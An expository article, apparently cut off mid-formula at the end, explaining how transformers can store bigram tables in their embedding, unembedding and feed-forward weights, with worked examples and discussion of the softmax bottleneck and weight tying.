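# How transformers store and look up bigram statistics

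## Bigram tables and the parts of a transformer

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring units in a text. A bigram table lists, for every possible first unit, how probable each second unit is. Such tables are much older than neural networks and were long a standard way to predict text. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It can store a bigram table in its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or compute one from its input text.

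Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, often start with bigrams because, according to Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), bigram predictions are arguably the simplest nontrivial ones and exist for every possible input. Language models also learn bigrams early. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a period of training when a model's predictions follow bigram probabilities more closely than those of longer sequences.

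### The table

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens a model can read and predict, and V is its length. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, V is 50,257.

The entry P(j|i) in a bigram table is the conditional probability that the next token is j, given that the current token is i. The simplest way to estimate it is to count how often j comes right after i in some text and divide by how often i occurs. Jurafsky and Martin do this for a set of questions people asked a restaurant-guide system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times there and "want" follows it 827 times, so P(want|i) is about 0.33. Each row covers every token that can follow a given token, so it sums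 to 1.

A bigram table predicts the next token from the current token alone. Given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", it predicts whatever usually follows "beautifully". This severely limits it as a language model, but makes the table easy to write down and check.

Real bigram tables are large and mostly empty. Jurafsky and Martin print the counts for eight words from the restaurant questions, chosen because they go together, but 32 of the 64 cells are still zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion cells. The web text used for the bigram model in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) contains roughly 130 million distinct pairs, which would fill about 5% of those cells.

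For working through the arithmetic, a vocabulary of three tokens is enough:

| Current token | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

B usually follows A, A follows B half the time, and C is slightly more likely to be followed by another C than by either A or B.

### A lookup is a matrix product

Neural networks have no instruction for "go to row B". What they do have is matrix multiplication, and that turns out to be sufficient. Represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 at the token's own index and 0 everywhere else. B is then (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the table gives

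0 × (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) + 1 × (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) + 0 × (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25),

which is row B. The zeros remove every other row. The same thing happens for any matrix with V rows, whatever the rows contain, so any part of a network that multiplies a one-hot vector by a matrix is performing a table lookup.

Here the vector is a row to the left of the matrix. Much of the interpretability literature instead writes vectors as columns to the right of the matrix. The product then selects a column, so the bigram table is transposed, with current tokens along the top. The formulas for transformer weights below use this column convention.

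### One token through a small transformer

Suppose a one-layer transformer has to predict the token that follows C, A, B. The current token is B.

In the first step, the embedding, the model multiplies B's one-hot vector x by the embedding matrix W_E, which has one column of d numbers for each token. This is the lookup just described, so the result is B's column. In practice d is far smaller than V. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used d = 512 with vocabularies of at least 32,000 tokens.

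That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running d-dimensional vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. Each later component reads the stream, computes a result and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one. It determines which positions to read from and what information to bring from them.

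To decide how much weight to give each position, the head multiplies the current position's vector by a query matrix W_Q and each position's vector by a key matrix W_K. A position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function, defined below, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Later positions get a score of minus infinity and therefore no weight, so the model cannot use the token it is supposed to predict. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as one object, the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K.

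To compute its output, the head multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix W_V, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Here too, only the product of the two matrices matters, and this product, W_O W_V, is called the OV matrix. It determines what an attended token contributes, while the QK matrix determines how much weight that token gets. Both are d by d matrices, but their rank is at most the head's smaller dimension, often 64 or 128.

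The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes after attention and works on each position separately. One matrix expands the d-dimensional vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix reduces the result to d dimensions. In the original transformer, the longer vector had 2,048 entries, four times d, and the nonlinear function replaced negative numbers with zero.

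At the end, the model multiplies the final residual vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The result is V raw scores called logits, one for each token that might come next. Softmax turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

probability of token j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V)).

This description leaves out positional information and layer normalisation. A transformer needs some information about the order of its tokens, which Vaswani and colleagues supplied by adding a position-dependent vector to each embedding. In most transformers, layer normalisation also rescales the residual vector before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a variable scaling factor.

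Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum of one term from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from the feed-forward layer. The embedding's term, W_U W_E x, is the contribution of the direct path from embedding to unembedding.

Attention is the only component of a transformer that moves information between positions. Without attention and position vectors, the output at each position depends only on the current token. A bigram table's predictions also depend only on the current token, so the embeddings or a feed-forward layer can store the table without attention.

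### Why the weights hold logarithms

The last operation in the model is a softmax, and this determines the form in which the table has to appear. Suppose the logits after token A were simply the probabilities in row A, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Softmax would turn them into about (0.25, 0.46, 0.28), which is much too flat. The logits that work are the logarithms. Exponentiating log P gives back P, the entries of P already sum to 1, and so the division changes nothing:

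softmax(log P) = P.

In natural logarithms, the three-token table becomes:

| Current token | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.303 | −0.357 | −1.609 |
| B | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| C | −1.204 | −1.204 | −0.916 |

Other logits give the same output. Adding 3 to every entry of row A, for example, gives (0.697, 2.643, 1.391). This multiplies each exponential by about 20, and the division cancels that factor, so the output is still (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Only the differences within a row matter. Here, B's logit has to exceed A's by log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. Someone looking for a bigram table in a trained model's weights should therefore expect log P plus an arbitrary constant for each row, and should compare differences within rows.

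Older bigram programs also store logarithms, because the probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers and soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids this problem. In a transformer, adding to a token's logit also multiplies that token's odds. If another component adds 2 to C's logit in row A, it multiplies C's odds by e², or about 7.4, and the output moves from (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to about (0.04, 0.31, 0.65).

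Most cells of a real bigram table are zero, and a transformer with an ordinary softmax output cannot match these zeros exactly. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so softmax never outputs an exact zero from finite logits. For example, it cannot produce the row (0.5, 0.5, 0). Logits of (0, 0, −10) come close, giving the third token a probability of about 0.00002, and a more negative third logit comes closer still. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves that if the data contain any such zeros, every finite setting of the weights leaves the loss above its theoretical minimum, and that under suitable conditions the loss approaches this minimum only as the weights grow without limit. This hardly matters for prediction, because a pair that never occurs in the training text may still appear in the next document, so a small positive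 probability is usually a better guess than zero.

### What training pushes towards

A language model learns any bigram table it contains during training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

Consider only the positions where the current token is A. If the true next-token probabilities are p and the model outputs q, the average loss at those positions is

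−Σ p_j log q_j = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the sum of p_j log(p_j/q_j). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. This follows from the fact that log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, which gives −KL = Σ p_j log(q_j/p_j) ≤ Σ (q_j − p_j) = 0.

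The true probabilities in row A are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). A model that predicts them exactly has a loss of 0.80, which is the row's entropy and the lowest loss possible. A model that gives each token a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. One that correctly gives B the highest probability but sets it too high, with (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), has a loss of 0.97.

If the model has access only to the current token, it must give the same output at every position where that token is A. The best such output is row A of the bigram table, and the same holds for B and C. The total loss is the sum of the rows' losses, each weighted by how often its token occurs, so the full bigram table minimizes it. Elhage and colleagues make this point about a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, which can at best approximate the bigram log-probabilities.

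The argument identifies the target, but a given model may not be able to reach it. The argument assumes that the model can set each row independently, which may not hold when d is much smaller than V. Because of the weighting, an error in a rare token's row also adds very little to the loss, so training may do little to correct it.

### Stored tables and prompt tables

The table described so far is the stored table, a summary of the training text that is fixed once training ends. It is in the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt (the text the model receives when someone uses it). Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". No rule of grammar predicts that pair, so a model must have learned it from its training text. It can then predict "Obama" even when "Barack" is the first word of the prompt.

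Suppose a story has a character with the invented name Tamsin Quorle, and each half of the name is one token. The two tokens never appear together in the training text, so the stored row for "Tamsin" gives "Quorle" almost no probability. But once the full name has appeared in the story, "Quorle" is a very good guess the next time "Tamsin" comes up. To make that guess, the model needs a prompt table, meaning bigram statistics from the prompt itself. It has to compute this table as it runs, using a procedure stored in its weights. The best-known procedure is a circuit of attention heads whose key component is the induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them.

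In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built an artificial training task around this distinction, in which some tokens follow a global bigram distribution and others follow one specific to the context. The two distributions can easily lead to different predictions. In the prompt A C A C A B A, the first three As are followed by C twice and B once, so row A of the prompt table is (0, 0.33, 0.67). Row A of the stored table is still (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The most likely token after the final A is therefore B under the stored table but C under the prompt table.

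## Storing the table in the embedding and unembedding matrices

The simplest transformer that can hold a bigram table has no layers, so the direct path is the entire model. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer and write it as the product W_U W_E.

The product of the unembedding and embedding matrices is a V by V matrix whose column i holds the logits for the token after token i. To reproduce the bigram table, entry j of column i must equal log P(j|i) plus a constant that is the same for every j. Whether this is possible depends on d, the number of dimensions the two matrices share.

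### One dimension per token

If d equals V, every table without zeros fits exactly. Let W_E be the identity matrix, so that each token's embedding is its own one-hot vector, and let W_U be the transpose of the log table. For the three-token example,

W_U = 
(−2.303, −0.693, −1.204)
(−0.357, −1.386, −1.204)
(−1.609, −1.386, −0.916).

Multiplying this by B's one-hot vector selects the middle column, (−0.693, −1.386, −1.386), and softmax turns that into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

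This construction stores the table entirely in the unembedding, but that choice is arbitrary. For any invertible d by d matrix M, replacing W_E with M W_E and W_U with W_U M⁻¹ leaves the product W_U W_E unchanged. The table is a property of this product, so inspecting only one of the matrices may reveal no trace of it.

### Fewer dimensions than tokens

Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so they have to compress. The three-token table fits in two dimensions, thanks to the free constant in each row. Subtracting A's logit from every entry in a row leaves the log-odds of each token against A:

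| Current token | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.946 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |

The first column is now all zeros and needs no storage. The other two numbers in each row are that token's embedding, which is (1.946, 0.693) for A, (−0.693, −0.693) for B and (0, 0.288) for C. The unembedding rows for A, B and C are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). After token A, the logits are then (0, 1.946, 0.693). Their exponentials are 1, 7 and 2, which normalize to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), as required.

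The same trick works for any table without zeros, so V − 1 dimensions always suffice. Using fewer requires some regularity in the table, measured by rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix. Each column of W_U W_E is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U, so the product has rank at most d. A model with d dimensions can therefore reproduce a table exactly only if some choice of row constants reduces the rank of the log table to d or less. This condition is also sufficient, because any matrix of rank d or less factors into two matrices of width d, which a zero-layer transformer can use as its unembedding and embedding matrices.

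Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, prove this condition for softmax language models in general. They also show that changing the row constants changes the rank by at most 1, since it only adds a multiple of the all-ones row to each row. So if the rank of the log table exceeds d + 1, no weights can reproduce every row. The exact minimum d is the rank of the log-odds table, because the row constants cancel there.

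For the three-token example that minimum is 2. A one-dimensional model with unembedding numbers 0, 1.946 and 0.693 for A, B and C, and an embedding of 1 for A, gets row A exactly right. The best it can do for row B is about (0.44, 0.22, 0.34) instead of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and for row C about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) instead of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). C's unembedding number lies between those of A and B, so C's logit always lies between theirs, and no embedding can make C the single most likely next token, as row C requires.

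Low rank is plausible when many tokens have similar next-token probabilities. If the vocabulary fell into 50 classes and all tokens in a class had the same next-token probabilities, the table would have at most 50 distinct rows, so 50 dimensions would be enough. Tokens in the same class could share an embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out a parallel with word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software used to represent words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that many of these embeddings also amount to factorising a matrix of log-likelihoods.

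### How much the softmax bottleneck matters

Yang and colleagues call the rank limit the softmax bottleneck. It applies to deep models as well as the zero-layer one, because the last vector before the unembedding has only d entries no matter what the layers compute. Even when a feed-forward layer stores the bigram table, its output must still pass through W_U.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" (Yang et al., 2017) argues that this limit on rank seriously restricts language models. It considers a matrix of next-token log probabilities with one row for each possible preceding text, whereas a bigram table has one row for each preceding token, and conjectures that the matrix's rank is very high. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history, and the paper doubts that a few hundred basic patterns could generate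 all such dependencies. Models at the time had a few hundred dimensions and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words.

Their remedy was a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several d-dimensional vectors for each context, puts each through its own softmax and averages the resulting probabilities. The rank limit no longer applies because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. They tested this in recurrent networks, the main kind of language model before transformers. On the Penn Treebank, a standard body of text with a 10,000-word vocabulary, an ordinary softmax with 400 dimensions produced log-probabilities of rank 400, while the mixture produced log-probabilities of rank 9,981. Test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. On a much larger corpus it fell from 42.8 to 37.1.

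Two controls support their explanation. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax, which adds the same number of parameters but keeps the rank limit, performed worse than the mixture. The mixture also didn't improve character-level models, whose vocabulary is too small for the rank limit to constrain them.

Still, rank is a crude measure of what a model loses. It counts every independent direction equally, however little each contributes, so a matrix of rank 9,981 may lie very close to one of rank 400. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) built tables of next-token probabilities after each four-token context and measured how closely matrices of limited rank could match them. One or two thousand dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000.

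The effect on predictions was milder. Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices of restricted rank for them. Performance got noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. In one model with a billion parameters, the restricted matrix could differ from the full one by more than half of the full matrix's norm before the loss rose much. By this measure, the bottleneck worsens predictions in small models but has little effect in those with several thousand dimensions.

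Basri and Jacobs (2026) present the most direct challenge in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. They require accurate probabilities only for the m most likely next tokens, rather than for the whole distribution. They prove that even a random output matrix can provide these for rather large values of m, and experiments with random and trained matrices support the bounds. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify, so the bottleneck still exists, but it mainly affects unlikely tokens, which matter less for most predictions.

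For m = 1, two dimensions are enough. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives a short proof that also shows how such a compressed table works. The unembedding rows of all V tokens lie at different points on a circle of radius 1. To predict token j, the model uses a vector of length α that points at j's row. At α = 0 all tokens have probability 1/V, and as α grows, j's probability rises towards 1. At some length in between, it equals the value in the table. Any token can be the most probable, because no point on a circle lies between others in the way that C's number lay between those of A and B.

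The proof does not show that the solution is usable. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens spaced evenly around the circle, neighbouring rows are almost identical. Giving one token a probability of 0.7 requires a vector about 200 million units long, and its two neighbours then get about 0.15 each, regardless of their probabilities in the bigram table. The neighbours' logits differ from that token's by about 1.5 in 200 million, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot resolve. More dimensions allow better-separated rows, but training still cannot find everything the weights can represent, and Godey and Artzi think this gap causes the real harm.

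### A bottleneck in the gradients

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction in which a small change alters the loss fastest. The gradient for the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones, a list of V numbers. Passing backwards through W_U reduces this list to d numbers before it reaches the embedding or any other layer that precedes the unembedding.

In the one-dimensional model, the prediction after token C is wrong, but C's embedding gets no gradient to correct it. The model predicts (0.342, 0.323, 0.335) and the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the error is about (0.042, 0.023, −0.065). Multiplying the error by the unembedding numbers and summing gives the gradient, 0.042 × 0 + 0.023 × 1.946 − 0.065 × 0.693, which is zero up to rounding.

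Godey and Artzi measured this loss in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 model families. In all of them, the part of the logit gradient that W_U discards has 95 to 99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part still has roughly 14 to 31% of that length, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths add up to the full gradient's squared length. This agrees with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 they report between the full gradient and its surviving part.

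To see whether this slows training, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. The models had the same layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, and the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the rank of the output matrix, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, a sixteenfold speedup. Average benchmark scores rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 50.4 at rank 1,024, but only to 50.8 at rank 4,096. A low-rank output matrix also limits what a model can express, so this experiment cannot show whether that limit or slower training caused the differences.

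An artificial language called SpamLang was meant to separate them. Each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol throughout. Every symbol therefore follows itself with probability 1, so the bigram table is the identity matrix, which two dimensions can represent as closely as desired by the circle argument. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with 576 dimensions on SpamLang. The models learned it easily with small vocabularies but did worse as the vocabulary grew. At 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate they tried.

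This result is suggestive, but the number of training texts per symbol fell as the vocabulary grew. Every run used the same 640,000 texts, or 625 per symbol in the smallest vocabulary and about five in the largest. A model that had to learn each symbol's row separately would struggle with five examples even without a gradient bottleneck.

A follow-up, Godey and Artzi's *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), supplies better evidence. It adds a second output that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position in the text, which gives the gradient another path back into the model. With this addition, models learned SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, where an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. That result alone is weak evidence, because SpamLang only requires pointing at an earlier token. The results on ordinary text are stronger evidence. Most of the benefit disappeared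 when the researchers let the new output make predictions but blocked its gradients from reaching the rest of the model. The new output also gave no benefit in models that read single bytes, where V is 257 and smaller than d.

The objection to storing a table in too few dimensions has changed since 2017. Yang and colleagues' theorem still holds, but such a model can assign accurate probabilities to the tokens most likely to follow each token. For models wider than about a thousand dimensions, the stronger objection is now that the narrow output slows learning.

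### When both matrices are the same

Many models save parameters through weight tying, which uses one matrix for both jobs by making W_U the transpose of W_E. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026), GPT-2 and Gemma use weight tying, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 ties the matrices in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 billion or more.

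Tying severely limits the direct path because it makes the scores symmetric, whatever the value of d. If w_i is the vector of token i, the logit for j after i is the dot product w_i · w_j, which is also the logit for i after j.

The probabilities need not be symmetric, because softmax divides each row by its own total. Call that total Z_i. Then

Z_i P(j|i) = exp(w_i · w_j) = Z_j P(i|j).

If token i occurs with a frequency proportional to Z_i, the left side is proportional to how often the pair i, j occurs and the right side to how often j, i does. Summing both sides over i confirms that a text generated from the table has these token frequencies in the long run. In such a text, every pair is as common as its reverse. Mathematicians call a process with this property a reversible Markov chain, and it is the only kind a tied direct path can express.

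The three-token table is not reversible, because a reversible chain would have the same probability of going around a cycle in either direction. The cycle from A to B to C and back to A has probability 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.0525, while the cycle from A to C to B and back to A has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. A tied direct path therefore cannot store this table, however many dimensions it has.

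Some reversible tables are out of reach as well. The squared distance between w_i and w_j cannot be negative, and working through the algebra gives

P(i|i) P(j|j) ≥ P(j|i) P(i|j).

Two tokens that mostly alternate, like "tick" and "tock", break this rule, because it requires each to follow itself at least as readily (in the sense of the product) as it follows the other. Layer normalisation, which the derivation leaves out, loosens these restrictions somewhat because it rescales each token's vector by a different factor, but it does not provide a general way to store word order.

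Many English word pairs, like "Barack Obama", rarely occur in reverse. Separate embedding and unembedding matrices can store such a pair easily if the unembedding row for "Obama" points along the embedding of "Barack", while the row for "Barack" does not align with the embedding of "Obama". With tied matrices, moving the two words' vectors closer together raises the logit for "Obama" after "Barack" and the logit for "Barack" after "Obama" by the same amount.

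Another layer then has to supply the direction. Take two dimensions, with "Barack" at (1, 0) and "Obama" at (0, 1). The tied direct path gives each name a logit of 1 for repeating itself and 0 for the other name. Now add a layer that multiplies the current vector by

M = 
(0, 0)
(5, 0)

and adds the result to the residual stream. After "Barack", M produces (0, 5) and the stream becomes (1, 5), so the logits are 1 for "Barack" and 5 for "Obama". After "Obama", M produces (0, 0) and nothing changes. The full map from embedding to logits is W_Eᵀ(I + M)W_E, which is not symmetric because M is not. Both feed-forward layers and attention heads can implement a matrix like this. In a tied model, then, the part of the bigram table that depends on word order has to sit largely outside the embeddings.

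Trained models show signs of a compromise between the two jobs. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 to its embedding. The untied model's own two matrices had a similarity of only 0.57 to each other. GPT-Neo and Pythia, another tied and untied pair, showed the same pattern. The tied matrix seems to end up closer to the unembedding because it receives much larger gradients from its output role early in training. When the researchers scaled up the gradients from the input role, this bias toward the unembedding shrank.

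This makes the tied matrix a poorer starting point for the layers that read it. The team trained a linear map for each layer that converts the residual stream into an estimate of the model's final prediction. Before the first layer, the KL divergence between this estimate and the final prediction was 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The map can be asymmetric, so the loss of word order does not explain the gap. However, the two models were trained on different versions of the data, which may account for some of it.

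### The direct path in deeper models

Adding layers does not remove the direct path, and its contribution to the logits still depends only on the current token. One might therefore expect the product W_U W_E in a trained model to contain the bigram table.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the direct path need not store the whole bigram table, because training pushes the sum of all the components' outputs towards the right answer, regardless of how much each one contributes. If other parts of the model already predict some of the bigram statistics, the direct path only has to supply the rest. In their experience, the rest often consists of pairs like "Barack Obama", which grammar does not predict.

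Suppose the true row for token A is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which corresponds to logits of (0, 1.946, 0.693). If a feed-forward layer contributes (0, 1.5, 0.5) after A, the direct path needs to add only (0, 0.446, 0.193). Applying softmax to the direct path's logits alone gives (0.26, 0.41, 0.32), so the direct path looks like a poor bigram table even though the complete model is exactly right.

In a tied model, the direct path can favor predictions that contradict the bigram table. A token's logit for following itself is w_i · w_i, the squared length of its vector, which is never negative and is often larger than its dot products with other tokens. The direct path alone would therefore tend to predict that the current token repeats, and later layers have to cancel this wherever repetition is unlikely. An untied model would have a similar problem if W_U undid the embedding, as the name "unembedding"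 suggests, because it would turn each token's vector back into that same token instead of predicting the next one.

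## Storing the table in feed-forward layers

If attention adds nothing to the residual stream, a feed-forward layer's only input is the current token's embedding. The layer can then look up the token's row with one hidden neuron per token, or with a single matrix that needs far fewer neurons but mixes up the rows once there are more tokens than dimensions. (A hidden neuron is one entry of the longer vector between the layer's two matrices.)

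### One neuron per token

Bietti and colleagues describe a layer in which each stored association has its own neuron. For a bigram table, the layer computes

F(x) = Σ_i v_i ReLU(w_E(i) · x − b).

Here w_E(i) is the embedding of token i, b is a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron i takes the dot product of the input with token i's embedding and subtracts b. If the result is positive, the neuron multiplies the vector v_i by it and adds the product to the residual stream.

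If every embedding has length 1, an embedding's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other embedding is smaller. A threshold between 1 and the largest of these smaller products therefore leaves only the current token's neuron active.

The three-token table fits in such a layer with two dimensions, for example with the embeddings in the table below. The dot products are 0.6 for A and B, −0.8 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, so b = 0.6 works, and the current token's neuron always has the value 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The unembedding rows are again (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the stream has to end at the log-odds from the previous section. The stream already contains the embedding, so the neuron supplies only the difference, and v is that difference divided by 0.4.

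| Token | Embedding | Stream needed at the end | Output vector v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1.946, 0.693) | (2.365, 1.733) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.693, −0.693) | (−3.233, −3.733) |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.288) | (2, −0.781) |

Suppose the current token is B. The three neurons compute 0.6 − 0.6, 1 − 0.6 and 0 − 0.6, which ReLU turns into 0, 0.4 and 0. The layer adds 0.4 × (−3.233, −3.733) = (−1.293, −1.493) to the stream, changing it from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.693, −0.693). The logits are (0, −0.693, −0.693), and softmax gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is row B of the table.

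A suitable threshold is easy to find in a larger model too. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, where the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Among all pairs of 50,257 such vectors, the largest is about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would work. The margin would be smaller in practice, because trained embeddings are not random and a real layer's input also contains position information and attention outputs.

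The main difficulty is width, because this construction needs 50,257 hidden neurons and a feed-forward layer in that model has 3,072. Sharing neurons between tokens can't reduce the number needed below about V/2, since an arbitrary table requires V unrelated output vectors of d numbers each and a layer with m neurons has only about 2dm weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the requirement is much weaker if the layer only has to rank the right token first.

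### Longer contexts

The same idea extends to n-gram models, which predict the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens. A bigram model is the case n = 2. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly, provided each attention head can put all its weight on one position.

In their main construction, each of n − 1 heads copies one of the previous tokens as a one-hot vector. A feed-forward layer then has one neuron for every possible sequence of n − 1 tokens. With n = 3 and the three-token vocabulary, the context "A, B" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with three entries for each position. The neuron for "A, B" adds the first and fifth entries, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 for "A, B" and 0 for "A, C", where the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. For "C, C" the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The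 nine neurons together form a one-hot vector for the whole context, and the output matrix holds the next-token log-probabilities for each of the nine contexts.

V neurons are enough for a bigram model, which has only one context token and so nothing to combine. A trigram model needs V² neurons, or about 2.5 billion with GPT-2's vocabulary, and each further token of context multiplies the number by V. The neuron count grows similarly for facts in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), where the lookup layer reserves three hidden neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer.

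Many neurons are needed because a linear layer cannot detect a specific pair of tokens. Bietti and colleagues point out that, given the sum of two tokens' vectors, a linear layer returns the sum of its outputs for each. It can raise a logit a little for A and a little for B, but it cannot respond only when A and B occur together, as a dedicated neuron can. Svete and Cotterell note that using a smaller representation of the context requires factorising the table of log-probabilities into matrices of lower rank, which is the same condition as in the previous section.

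Their theorem is about what a transformer can represent, and they do not suggest that trained models use these mechanisms. They also give one version with n − 1 layers of one head each and another with a single head in a single layer, so there is no single place to look for an n-gram table in a trained model.

### A single matrix as an associative memory

For bigrams, one matrix can replace all V neurons. Bietti and colleagues use a feed-forward layer with no nonlinearity, so that it simply multiplies its input by a d by d matrix, and show that the following matrix holds the table:

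W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log P(j|i) w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, the matrix formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector. Multiplying w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ by an input x gives w_U(j), the unembedding vector of token j, scaled by the dot product of w_E(i) and x. When x resembles token i's embedding, the result therefore raises token j's logit. A matrix that stores input-output pairs as a sum of outer products is called an associative memory.

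If the embeddings are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the lookup is exact. For current token k, every term with i ≠ k vanishes, which leaves

W_F w_E(k) = Σ_j log P(j|k) w_U(j).

If the unembedding vectors are also orthonormal, multiplying by W_U gives log P(j|k) as the logit for each token j. With one-hot vectors for the three-token example, W_F is the transposed log table, which the zero-layer model stored in W_U.

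After token B, the residual stream still contains B's embedding, (0, 1, 0), which would raise the logit for another B by 1. Subtracting the identity matrix from W_F cancels this increase. Bietti and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the embedding and unembedding vectors separately at random, which makes the two sets nearly perpendicular to each other.

An ordinary feed-forward layer can also act as this matrix. Because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), two neurons per dimension are enough to carry the input through unchanged, and the layer's second matrix can then apply W_F. This takes 2d neurons regardless of vocabulary size, fewer than the 4d in a standard layer.

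### How interference grows

No more than d vectors can be orthonormal in d dimensions. When V is larger than d, some embeddings overlap, and the matrix returns a mixture of rows. Write r_i for the output vector that encodes row i. The result for token k is

W_F w_E(k) = r_k + Σ_{i≠k} (w_E(i) · w_E(k)) r_i.

In the earlier example with two-dimensional embeddings, A and B overlap by 0.6 and B and C do not overlap, so after B the matrix returns (−0.693, −0.693) + 0.6 × (1.946, 0.693) = (0.474, −0.277). Leaving the direct path aside, the probabilities are (0.297, 0.478, 0.225), which makes B the most likely next token instead of A. No other matrix would correct all three rows, because C's embedding equals −1.25 times A's plus 0.75 times B's, so a linear layer's outputs for A and B determine its output for C. The one-neuron-per-token layer avoids this constraint because it applies a threshold.

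For larger vocabularies, *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) gives a formula for how closely the retrieved vector points in the right direction. If the stored outputs have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the retrieved vector and the correct one is

1 / √(1 + the sum of the squared overlaps).

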